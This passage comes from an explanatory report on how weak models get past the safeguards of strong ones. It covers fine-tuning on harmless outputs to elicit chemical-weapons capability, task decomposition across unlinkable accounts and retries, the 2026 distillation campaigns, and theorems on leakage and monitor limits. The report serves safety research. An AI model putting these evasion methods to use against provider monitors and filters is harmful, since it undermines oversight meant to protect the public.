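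Refusals make both problems worse. The final reward does not distinguish a refused question from any other failure, even if the rest of the plan was good. A task that needs several answers can fail because of one refusal, and the strictest models in Brown and colleagues' experiment refused many of the subqueries. Refusals could therefore leave the small model with few early successes to learn from.

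The harmless systems largely avoided this situation. Nielsen and colleagues write that the Conductor did not have the usual difficulty finding early successes because its worker models were powerful. They also gave it examples of plans that had worked. Asawa and colleagues removed 44 of their 100 software problems before training because the large model had failed all five attempts at each one.

None of these obstacles is absolute. They are least severe in hacking, where success is often easy to check and some open models can already do part of the work alone. They are most severe for long tasks that are hard to verify and close to subjects that providers restrict tightly.

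### Indirect support for the prediction

The systems that learned to direct larger models through reinforcement learning were trained on tasks the larger models were willing to do. None of the misuse experiments tested the whole 2024 prediction. Brown and colleagues trained their decomposer by imitation, Russinovich and colleagues did not train their orchestrators for the job, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train attackers, but only to jailbreak.

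A direct test would compare the same weak orchestrator before and after reinforcement learning, with the same strong model, on tasks that the strong model refuses and the weak one cannot do alone. None of these studies made that comparison. Their indirect evidence makes the prediction plausible but gives no basis for estimating the size of the effect.

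## Training a weak model on a strong model's answers

A weak model that directs a stronger one needs it for every task. Distillation, which trains the weak model on the stronger one's outputs, lets the weak model work alone afterwards. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Helen Toner, who leads a Georgetown University centre on technology and security, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026).

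### Answers, reasoning and grades

In the simplest form, the weak model imitates answers. The strong model p answers a question x with text y, and training changes the weak model π to make that text more probable. The goal is to maximize

E[log π(y | x)], with y drawn from p(y | x)

The gradient of this quantity is E[∇ log π(y | x)], which is the policy gradient with every reward set to 1 and the strong model writing the responses. A weak model that would fail all eight of its own attempts can still learn, because it doesn't have to find a good answer by itself. It also gets a training signal from every token of the answer, rather than a single reward for the whole answer.

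A weak model can also learn to imitate a strong model's reasoning. Many strong models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and the final answers alone don't show how the model reached them. Training on the steps as well can teach the weak model a method that works on new problems. Providers know this, and several hide the raw reasoning or show only a summary.

The third use of the strong model is as a grader, whose scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The weak model then learns from its own mistakes, which it can't do by imitation. But every new attempt needs a new grade, whereas a trainer can reuse stored answers. The weak model may also learn to get high scores for bad answers, as some small models have.

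### Harmless answers and harmful tasks

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested whether training a model to imitate harmless answers makes it better at harmful tasks. They asked a strong model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment) roughly 5,000 harmless questions from a field close to the harmful one, filtered to remove anything directly useful for chemical weapons. They used the answers to train open models that do not refuse requests, then tested those models on eight tasks about chemical weapons.

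They report the share of the capability gap that training closed. If W is the weak model's score before training, F its score afterwards and S the score of a jailbroken strong model, then

share recovered = (F − W) / (S − W)

For example, a weak model whose score rises from 1.0 to 2.2 when the strong model scores 4.0 has recovered 40% of the gap. Of the four weak models, Llama 3.3 70B recovered the most, averaging 38.8% across the eight tasks. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered 24.7%. It probably started further behind, so its gain in points may have been closer to the larger model's than these percentages suggest.

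Two controls tested whether the strong model was necessary. The weak model trained on questions and answers it wrote itself in one, and on open textbooks in the other. Both used similar amounts of text, and both produced little improvement or made the model worse. But the textbooks ran only from high school to undergraduate level, so the control doesn't rule out that more advanced public material would help. Kaunismaa and colleagues also controlled the length of the answers, since their scoring methods tend to favour longer ones.

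The table shows how much of the gap Llama 3.3 70B recovered with different training data. The gap is always between Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even when a newer model supplied the answers.

| Source and type of answers | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, closest harmless field | 38.8 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet, closest harmless field | 47.2 |
| Claude 4 Opus, closest harmless field | 71.1 |
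| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second set of questions: closest field | 33.7 |
| The same, neighbouring field | 28.6 |
| The same, three more distant fields | 7.4–16.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, harmful answers | 50.9 |

Within both Anthropic's and OpenAI's model families, each newer model made a better teacher. An attacker can therefore improve the same open model again whenever a stronger closed one appears. One task substantially raises the 71.1% average. The trained Llama did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that task and recovered about 180% of the gap. The other seven tasks average about 56%.

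More data also helped, but unevenly. On three tasks, the model kept improving up to 10,000 answers, while on some others it stopped improving after about 500. A model that needs only 500 answers has probably learned to use knowledge it already had. This would fit Kaunismaa and colleagues' name for the method, an elicitation attack.

Strict filters did not prevent the gains. One experimental version of Claude, whose filters had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks, refused 99.92% of the original harmless science questions. Kaunismaa and colleagues still obtained 4,035 harmless answers from it by asking other questions, and Llama recovered 49.0% of the gap after training on those answers.

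### Style, general skill and harmful skill

A model trained on Claude's answers might learn to sound like Claude without becoming more accurate. One of the two scoring methods was poor at telling imitation from accuracy because it partly measured resemblance to Claude. It counted technical keywords that often appeared in a Claude model's answers, and by this measure Llama recovered 61.5% of the gap. In a check on harmless tasks, however, expert-vetted published procedures contained only about 40% of the keywords, no more than the untrained Llama's answers did, while Claude's answers contained 82%.

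The 38.8% comes from a better method, in which a jailbroken Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each part of an answer with reference answers. This method agreed with human experts on 88% of 120 pairs of answers, compared with 75% for keyword counting and 72% for choosing the longer answer. But when the researchers planted serious mistakes in good answers, it lowered the score for only 50.9% of those answers, so an answer can score well and still contain a mistake that would make it fail in practice.

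The results for distant fields are the best evidence that Llama learned more than style. Answers from those fields were similar in length and format to the others, but training on them recovered only 7.4–16.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for the closest field. If the gains from distant fields came entirely from style, style would account for between a fifth and a half of the improvement from the closest field. The true share is probably lower, because answers about another science can also teach some relevant skill.

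Llama seems to have gained skill in the surrounding field, which it could then apply to harmful tasks. Harmless answers produced about two-thirds of the improvement that harmful ones did (33.7 / 50.9), and Kaunismaa and colleagues estimate that safeguards reduced the recovery by a third. Choosing a newer teacher more than made up for this reduction, since harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus improved Llama more than harmful ones from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

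Anthropic, where some of these researchers worked, later made a broader claim in its September 2026 report on misuse. It said its own research had found that distilling a frontier model can help produce dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. The weak results for distant fields seem to contradict this, but they involved thousands of answers, while the campaigns Anthropic described collected millions of exchanges and often sought reasoning. General reasoning ability may carry over between fields better than what a model learns from ordinary answers. The claim is hard to assess without published figures, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging copying.

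### The copying campaigns of 2026

The largest known efforts to train on the answers of another company's model had commercial aims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign in real time but did not name a company behind it. Google had seen similar attempts by private companies and researchers around the world.

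On the same day, OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of collecting its models' outputs. OpenAI told the committee that it had detected new methods of evading its defences (Taipei Times, 2026) and that DeepSeek employees had written code to gather outputs automatically (The News). Published reports on the memo give no figures for the number of accounts or exchanges involved. DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

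Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said the companies mainly sought skill in reasoning, programming and using tools. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April.

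Anthropic's September report covers seven companies and gives much larger counts. The periods differ, and Alibaba's period overlaps the one in the June letter, so the figures are not directly comparable.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts reported | Main uses of Claude's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one of two pools | Reasoning for imitation |
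| Moonshot | May–July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one operation | Replies to customers, reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given | Replies to customers, reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation | Reasoning, grading, cleaning data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | Imitation, reinforcement learning, grading |

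The other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, relied at least partly on exchanges between Claude and other users. SenseTime bought records of them from data vendors. MiniMax, according to Anthropic, set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect the exchanges that passed through it. Such exchanges are especially hard for a provider to protect because the requests come from ordinary customers with their own reasons for asking.

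Some of the companies used Claude as a grader. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude as the reward model for reinforcement learning by having it score answers against lists of criteria. Zhipu later used Claude to judge its models' outputs and to score and filter training data, and Xiaomi used it to judge the quality of some answers. Anthropic doesn't report how many exchanges were for grading or how much the grades improved any model. Strong models also wrote practice tasks, which reinforcement learning requires in large numbers.

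Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and patterns across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated their timing. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 each. Anthropic detected MiniMax's first campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

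### Disputes over the accusations

Outsiders cannot check most of these counts because they come from the providers' private records. But there is other evidence that the practice is widespread. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that Chinese organizations were using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train rival models (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

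It is less clear how much the models trained this way depend on distillation. The US National Security Agency and two other agencies, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. Toner had told senators in April that there was strong evidence of distillation, but that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. In Toner's view, distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model, and Chinese researchers are innovative in their own right.

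The agencies' account also has a timing error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 was available by early 2025.

In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 for its Kimi K3 model. According to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, a Moonshot employee replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked about training a frontier model in 15 days. Several outside experts also objected that the government had given no evidence and that a model's output is not under copyright.

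The short interval makes it implausible that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but two weeks could be enough for a final round of training on them. The American agencies repeated in September that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable data for K3. In its report that month, Anthropic named only the Opus models in its account of Moonshot. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

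China rejected the July accusation and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). In September it warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). When the state newspaper *Global Times* covered the June letter, Alibaba had not answered its request for comment (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to protect a monopoly. Anthropic later included SenseTime among the companies it accused.

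### Distillation or live consultation

An attacker with one harmful task usually needs far fewer queries to consult a strong model than to distil it. In Russinovich and colleagues' matched hacking case, Gemma succeeded with three consultations per attempt. At that rate, the 5,000 answers in the main distillation experiment would cover about 1,700 attempts. Distillation becomes more efficient when the attacker wants to carry out very many similar tasks or give the ability to other people.

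Money is not much of an obstacle to training on a strong model's answers or to consulting the model directly. The 5,000 questions and answers came to 9.7 million tokens, which would cost about $146 at an assumed $15 per million. Training a model with 70 billion parameters also requires suitable hardware and some expertise, whereas an orchestrator can start consulting a strong model without any training.

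Distillation can also reveal less to the provider. A consultant receives questions about the actual task, however well the orchestrator disguises them, but distillation questions can all be about something harmless, and the provider sees none of the harmful work that comes later. Providers detected the commercial campaigns largely through their size and coordination. Alibaba's was about 30,000 times as large as the 5,000 exchanges that Kaunismaa and colleagues used, so detecting such campaigns is little evidence that a provider would notice a small one. Toner warned that tighter controls are likely to flag legitimate customers.

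A provider can't cut off a distilled model, but the model's new ability is limited to what the training covered. An orchestrator can ask about any subject as the need arises and can switch to a stronger model when the provider releases one, while a distilled model needs new data to do either. The steep drop between the closest field and more distant ones suggests that small datasets work well only when the attacker knows in advance which field will matter. Neither study's main experiments compared the two methods on the same tasks, so it isn't known which produces more uplift.

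An attacker can also combine these methods, as Brown and colleagues did on a small scale when they trained a decomposer on o3-mini's examples and then used it against other strong models. Some attackers may benefit from distillation done by others, because anyone who downloads a distilled model's published weights gets the ability it gained without querying the original provider. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models, and Qwen3.6-27B was one of the weak orchestrators that Russinovich and colleagues tested. Zhipu sought hacking skills from American models shortly before it released GLM-5.3, one of the agents that completed split tasks in DecompBench. Nobody has measured how much of either model's ability came from the American models.

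## What can be proved about repeated queries

Unlike an experiment, a theorem covers every model or monitor that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has tested or built, so its value depends on how realistic those assumptions are. Researchers have proved results about what an attacker can extract through many permitted queries and what a provider can do to prevent it.

### Harmful results from permitted parts

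Most filters judge one text at a time. Let P be the set of texts that a provider permits. The filter passes any text in P and replaces anything else with a permitted text, such as a refusal. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, pointed out that even a filter that never makes a mistake guarantees only that each separate text is in P. A harmful text w can still be a combination of permitted parts:

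w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Each part eᵢ is in P, and the structure S determines how the parts fit together. A user can request each part in a separate conversation, so a filter that checks one part has no access to the others or to S.

The parts can be as small as single letters, which no useful service can forbid. In principle, two permitted outputs are enough, because a choice between them conveys one bit and any text can be written as bits. Glukhov and colleagues describe only one exception, a service restricted to a fixed list of approved exchanges, and checking every combination of those exchanges could be impractical.

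The letters also show a limit of the argument. A model that outputs single letters does not help an attacker, because anyone who can put them in the right order already knows the text. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker must know S and what to request. The danger therefore depends on how much of the difficulty lies in the parts rather than the structure, which the argument does not measure. In the consultant experiments, some weak orchestrators failed even with a strong model's answers, probably because they could not supply the structure.

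### A measure of leakage

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats the harmfulness of an output as a quantity instead of a yes-or-no question. It distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary, such as a jailbreaker, tries to make the strong model produce a forbidden text, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary tries to work out a forbidden answer from permitted ones, so it can succeed partly.

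Let q be a harmful question, a\* its correct answer, and h the record of the attacker's exchanges with the strong model. The weak model's confidence in the correct answer is p(a\* | q) before the exchanges and p(a\* | h, q) afterwards. The leakage is

p(a\* | h, q) · log [ p(a\* | h, q) / p(a\* | q) ]

The logarithm measures how many times larger the attacker's confidence has become. The factor in front gives more weight to gains that leave the attacker nearly certain. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% gives only 0.02, although both are ninefold. If an attacker starts by guessing among four options and ends up 90% sure, the leakage is 1.15.

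Uplift counts correct answers, whereas leakage also rises when the weak model becomes more confident in an answer it already favoured. Leakage is especially large when the weak model starts out confidently wrong. If its probability for the correct answer rises from 1% to 90%, the leakage is 4.05, so a few such questions can dominate the average.

In the 2024 experiments, small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters sent subqueries to Llama 3.1 70B, which had filters on its inputs and outputs. Each attack used two rounds of three subqueries. The researchers compared the attack with PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, on questions that one of the filters would have blocked.

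| Weak model and subject | Leakage from splitting | Leakage from PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Splitting leaked more in every row, though the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be chance. The biology questions came from a pool of only 35. The conference version, *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (2025), used 744 questions, three weak models and four strong ones, and again found that splitting leaked more. One of the strong models had undergone training meant to make it forget hazardous knowledge. However, subject experts had not considered the questions or answers explicitly dangerous, so the results show that information got past the filters but don't show that the attackers learned how to do something harmful.

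### How leakage adds up

A provider cannot know in advance exactly what its model will answer, so the theory uses expected leakage, an average over the possible answers. Suppose a safeguard keeps the expected leakage of any single query to at most ε. For k queries, Glukhov and colleagues state the bound

total leakage ≤ kε + dependence

The first term grows in proportion to the number of queries. If each query leaks at most 0.05, for example, 20 queries contribute at most 1. The dependence term covers answers that reveal more together than they do separately.

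The second term can account for all of the leakage. Suppose one answer is a random digit, and another is the last digit of the sum of that random digit and a secret one. Either answer alone reveals nothing about the secret, so ε is zero, but subtracting the first from the second, modulo 10, reveals it completely. In a decomposition attack, the attacker looks for questions whose answers combine in a similar way, so a limit on each answer gives little protection unless the provider can also limit the dependence between answers.

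Glukhov and colleagues note that the dependence term vanishes if the truth fully determines every reply. However, the bound as they stated it in 2024 can fail for their measure even then. Suppose a question has three possible answers, a harmful one with a 10% chance of being correct and two harmless ones with 45% each. The attacker asks in one query whether the first harmless answer is correct, and in another whether the second is. If the harmful answer is correct, either reply alone raises the attacker's confidence in it from 10% to 18%, and the two together raise it to 100%. The expected leakage is 0.06 for each reply but 0.23 for both, almost twice the 0.12 that the bound allows.

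The mistake arises because the proof treats a sum over harmful answers as if it covered all answers. The bound does hold for mutual information, a standard measure of what the attacker learns about every possible answer. A provider could limit mutual information instead, but this would also restrict replies that only make the attacker more certain of something harmless, a restriction that Glukhov and colleagues designed their measure to avoid.

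A related result, from *Bits Leaked per Query*, is that an attacker needs at least log(1/δ) / I queries to reduce its chance of error to δ, where I is the information that each query leaks. At 0.1 bits per query, an attacker that accepts a 1% chance of error needs at least 67 queries (6.64 / 0.1), and doubling the leak halves this minimum. The paper's experiments covered jailbreaks, leaked system prompts and relearning attacks, but not split tasks.

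### The cost of a guarantee

Glukhov and colleagues propose a defence based on randomized response, a method that protects people's privacy in surveys. The service returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply. To keep expected leakage within ε, it sets

t = min(ε / M, 1)

where M is the most that any single answer could be expected to leak. Suppose M is 0.5 and the provider wants to limit 20 queries to a total of 1. Even if the dependence term is zero and the leakages simply add, ε must be 0.05, so t is 0.1 and the service answers only one request in ten. For 100 queries, it could answer only one in fifty.

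Empty replies are useless to ordinary users, so the service's usefulness falls to the same fraction t. The provider could limit this loss by applying the defence only to sensitive subjects, but it would first have to identify every request that might contribute to a harmful answer. It would also need to know M, the worst case over all attackers, harmful questions and prompts, and nobody knows how to calculate M for a real model.

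They also prove a limit on any defence that keeps leakage within ε. If an ordinary user's question has almost the same answer as a harmful one, the user can learn little more than ε, apart from whatever the reply reveals about harmless answers to the harmful question. The limit could severely affect a vaccine researcher but hardly affects a historian.

The guarantee covers k queries in total, including repeats. An attacker who sends 20 queries from each of ten accounts has sent 200, so a provider can apply the limit only if it can tell which accounts belong to the same attacker.

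### Hiding a question from an oracle

*On Hiding Information from an Oracle* (Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian, 1989) studies a stricter version of this problem, in which a weak party wants to know f(x) but cannot compute it. A powerful party, the oracle, will compute f for any input. The weak party wants to disguise x as another input y, obtain f(y), and work out f(x) from the reply, without letting the oracle infer x.

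Their main result was negative and concerns NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. If a weak party could solve one of these with a single oracle while revealing only the length of x, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of classes of increasingly hard problems, would collapse to its third level. Most complexity theorists think this very unlikely. A more powerful oracle would not help, because the obstacle is the secrecy requirement.

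With several oracles that cannot communicate, the answer changes completely. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, describe a construction by Beaver and Feigenbaum that works for every yes-or-no function of n bits, using n + 1 oracles:

1. Rewrite f as a polynomial g of degree at most n, using arithmetic in a finite number system. The polynomial agrees with f whenever all the inputs are 0 or 1.
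2. Choose a random direction c and n + 1 different non-zero numbers α₁, …, αₙ₊₁.
3. Ask oracle i for the value of g at the point x + αᵢc.
4. The replies are n + 1 points on the curve G(Z) = g(x + Zc). This is a polynomial in one variable with degree at most n, so the points determine it completely. Its value at zero is g(x), which equals f(x).

For example, suppose the weak party wants to know whether two secret bits are both 1. The polynomial is x₁x₂, and the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 5. Suppose both bits are 1, the random direction is (2, 3), and the three numbers are 1, 2 and 3. The oracles receive the points (3, 4), (0, 2) and (2, 0), and reply 2, 0 and 0. The only polynomial of degree at most two that fits these replies is 1 + Z², which equals 1 at Z = 0, so the answer is yes.

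Each oracle receives a point that is equally likely to be any of the 25 possible pairs, whatever the secret bits are. If two oracles compared their points, they could narrow down x, so the secrecy depends on the oracles not sharing them.

Later work reduced the number of oracles. Fortnow and Szegedy, in *On the Power of Two-Local Random Reductions*, report that n / (c log n) oracles are enough for any positive constant c. With c equal to 1 and a base-2 logarithm, a 1,000-bit input needs about 100 oracles instead of 1,001. They also proved that two oracles that each reply with one bit cannot handle NP-hard problems in this way unless the hierarchy collapses. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) shows that two oracles are enough for any yes-or-no function under the stronger condition that they have never colluded, even before the questions begin. Beaver, Feigenbaum and colleagues,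 in *Instance-Hiding Proof Systems*, added protocols that convince the weak party that the answer is right without revealing its input.

These theorems concern exact computation and strict secrecy, but an attacker needs only a plausible cover. A provider may infer that a question about network software has a 5% chance of being part of an attack, which would break the secrecy condition, and still answer because most people who ask it are harmless. The one-oracle limit therefore does not protect providers. The construction is also not a practical attack on a chatbot, because its questions are random points on an artificial polynomial, and a language model has no way to evaluate such a polynomial for a task like writing a program.

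The comparison is still useful because it shows how much depends on whether the parties answering the queries can pool their information. One provider may answer and record all of an attacker's subqueries but still be unable to tell which ones belong together.

### Identical logs with different outcomes

Sun, Zhao and colleagues analyse this problem from the provider's side in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026). They distinguish a linkable group (requests the service can connect to each other) from an access coalition (whoever ends up holding the answers). One attacker may use many accounts that the service cannot connect.

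Suppose three accounts each request one part of a harmful program. A single attacker might control all three and combine the answers on a private computer, or the accounts might belong to three strangers who never meet. The log can be identical in both cases, including the wording and timing of the requests. A monitor that relies only on the log must then make the same decisions in both cases, even though just one is an attack.

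Further analysis of the same log cannot distinguish the two cases. Sun and colleagues prove that risk scores, summaries, draft answers and the model's internal activations would also be the same in both, because the service computes them all from the same requests. New evidence from outside the log, such as a verified identity or a record of how somebody used the answers, could distinguish them.

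This result means that a provider can't be certain that requests come from an attacker, though it can still have good reason to suspect it. If three new accounts request matching parts within a minute, they may be much more likely to belong to one attacker than to three strangers. Calculating how well a provider can detect attackers requires a further assumption about how closely they resemble ordinary users.

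### The price of blocking one attempt

Sun and colleagues make assumptions that strongly favor the defender. The defender has the full log, unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of what each answer would contribute to every harmful task. The attacker requests each piece once, in a way fixed beforehand, and succeeds only if it receives all the pieces.

Suppose cᵢ ordinary users also request piece i. The key assumption, role exchangeability, is that given the defender's information, the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of these cᵢ + 1 requests. If the defender blocks the attacker's request with probability bᵢ, it must then block each ordinary request for that piece with the same probability, so it blocks cᵢbᵢ ordinary requests in expectation.

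Blocking any one piece stops the attack, so the chance of stopping it is at most the sum of the bᵢ. The way to block the fewest ordinary requests is to concentrate on the piece that the fewest ordinary users want. If d ordinary users want that piece, stopping the attack with probability s requires blocking at least ds ordinary requests.

With several tasks, let D be the sum of their values of d. To hold every task's success rate to at most q, the defender must stop each one with probability at least 1 − q, which costs at least D(1 − q). If it can afford to block B ordinary requests on average, the lowest attack success rate (ASR) it can guarantee for every task is therefore

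ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D)

A defender can achieve this with one random decision. With probability B/D (or always, if B exceeds D), it blocks all requests for the least-wanted piece of every task, and otherwise it blocks nothing. The formula assumes that tasks do not share pieces. If they do, one block can protect several tasks and the defender does better.

For example, a task might have three pieces that 10, 40 and 200 ordinary users want, so D is 10. A provider willing to block 1% of the 250 ordinary requests can block 2.5 on average. That is a quarter of the ordinary requests for the first piece, so the attacker still has a 75% chance of success. Blocking every request for the first piece would stop the attack completely, but it would also block 4% of ordinary requests.

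A task is therefore easy to block if at least one essential piece has few legitimate uses, because the provider can refuse that piece with little effect on ordinary users. The difficult tasks are those in which ordinary users commonly request every piece.

### Recognizable ordinary users

Exchangeability fails if ordinary users are recognizable. Suppose the people who legitimately need a certain piece use the same accounts for months, while the attacker uses a new account for each request. The provider can then block new accounts that request this piece and serve the familiar ones. Each ordinary account is blocked only once, so the harm is small when averaged over its many later requests. If ordinary users also arrive through new accounts that the provider cannot link, account age does not distinguish them from the attacker.

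Sun and colleagues calculated that, for their collection of tasks, stopping every single-attempt attack required blocking about 0.8% of ordinary requests for the same pieces if those users were easy to recognize, and 17.5% if every user was new. They also sampled 800 random groupings between these extremes. When at most 1% of these ordinary requests could be blocked, a policy of blocking new accounts left a median attack success rate of 80%, with most values between 36% and 91%. The outcome depends heavily on how people use their accounts, and Sun and colleagues had no data on that.

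### The effect of retries

An attacker that can try again may need to get lucky only once per piece. Let rᵢ be the chance that one request for piece i gets through, and suppose the attacker can make R independent attempts at each piece. It fails to get a piece only if all R attempts fail, so the chance of getting every piece is

V_R = ∏ᵢ [1 − (1 − rᵢ)^R]

Suppose a task has four pieces and each request has an independent 30% chance of getting through. With one attempt per piece, the attacker succeeds 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). With five attempts per piece, the chance of getting any one piece is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%, and the chance of getting all four is 48%. With ten, the chances rise to 97% and 89%. A monitor that stops 70% of the relevant requests may therefore seem effective when tested on single requests but fail to stop an attacker who keeps trying.

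As R grows, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100% unless at least one piece has no chance of getting through. To guarantee that, the provider must always block some piece. If it can't distinguish ordinary requests for that piece from the attacker's, it must always block those too.

Retries also cost the defender more in a way that has nothing to do with luck. Ordinary users try again when a service blocks them, so consistently refusing a piece produces R blocked requests for each of these users instead of one. Let β be the share of ordinary requests the provider blocks, and let d now be the share of ordinary users who want the least-wanted pieces. Sun and colleagues prove that the best guarantee becomes

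ASR = max(0, 1 − β / (d[R − (R − 1)β]))

With a 1% limit and the easily recognized users described above, the defender can stop every attack if nobody retries. Two attempts per piece raise the attacker's success rate to 37%, and sixteen raise it to 92%.

That second effect depends on how the provider counts harm. If it counts people who never receive an answer instead of blocked requests, R disappears from the formula. A person whose request fails sixteen times then counts once, and the defender's best guarantee is the same as without retries. A provider might reasonably care about either number. But the defender in the theory always recognizes a retry, and a real one may not. A real monitor that judges each reworded request afresh still gives the attacker the extra chances described by V_R.

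The attacker also learns more from retries than the provider does. When a query is blocked, the attacker learns that one approach failed, but the provider does not learn whether it stopped an attacker or an ordinary user. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues, an attacker that learned only from allow and block decisions raised its success rate from 47.2% to 99.4%. It used a much simpler method than the attackers trained with GRPO did.

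### The test on 91 tasks

The experiments began with about 500 synthetic programming tasks for cyberattacks, which ran only in an isolated environment. Sun and colleagues kept a task if DeepSeek's models refused the whole task, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that doesn't refuse requests failed at it alone, and the same Qwen model could complete it by splitting it into requests that DeepSeek's models answered. Of the 491 tasks screened, 262 qualified.

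Language models then rewrote each request in harmless contexts, and a program checked that the answers supplied the same function. The main collection contains the 91 tasks with at least ten such matches for every piece, for a total of 365 pieces and 11,393 matched harmless requests. By the formula, D is 1,998, so the attacker would have a 94% chance of success (1 − 114/1,998) even against the ideal defender, if the defender blocked no more than 1% of the matched requests and every user was new.

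A provider could, however, choose to defend only some tasks. Blocking 2.2% of the matched requests is enough to stop the quarter of tasks that are easiest to defend.

The test included ten policies, including one with no defence. A usable policy could deny at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated background traffic. The researchers set the thresholds on one part of the collection and evaluated the policies on 21 other tasks, with one attempt per piece.

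| Policies | Attack success (%) | Matched requests denied (%) | Within both caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Four monitors that blocked no attack pieces | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| One monitor that summarized earlier requests | 97.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Three other monitors | 93.9–94.6 | 1.3–1.4 | No |
| Exact record of everyone's pieces | 0 | 22.3 | No |

All ten policies either let nearly every attack through or exceeded a cap. The researchers told the last policy exactly which piece each request supplied, which no real monitor would know. When it treated all users as one person, it stopped every attack but also blocked many ordinary users whose requests happened to complete a set. When it kept a separate record for each recognizable group of requests, it denied no matched requests, but attackers using new accounts always succeeded.

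Another test used 11 families of tasks that the defences had not been built or tuned on. In the version with the most matched requests, every policy within the caps let at least 99% of attacks through on the first attempt and all of them on the second. Under easier conditions, one defence had held attack success to about 9% and another to zero, but a single retry raised both rates to about 99%.

### Requests that look the same by design

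The researchers designed the experiment so that the attacker's requests looked like everyone else's. They repeatedly changed which of the matched requests counted as the attacker's while keeping everything visible to the monitor the same, so no monitor could consistently do better than chance at picking out the attacker's request. The experiment confirms that the theory works as expected when its assumption holds and measures how real monitors perform in that situation, but it does not show that real attackers' requests look like everyone else's.

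Sun and colleagues checked whether the original attack requests differed from the harmless ones. At first a simple word-based score separated them almost perfectly, because every harmless request began with the same 162-character passage. Once they removed the shared template text, all eight scores they tested fell close to chance. This supports the assumption somewhat, but the harmless requests were rewrites of the attack requests, so the two were likely to be similar anyway. Requests from real programmers might differ more.

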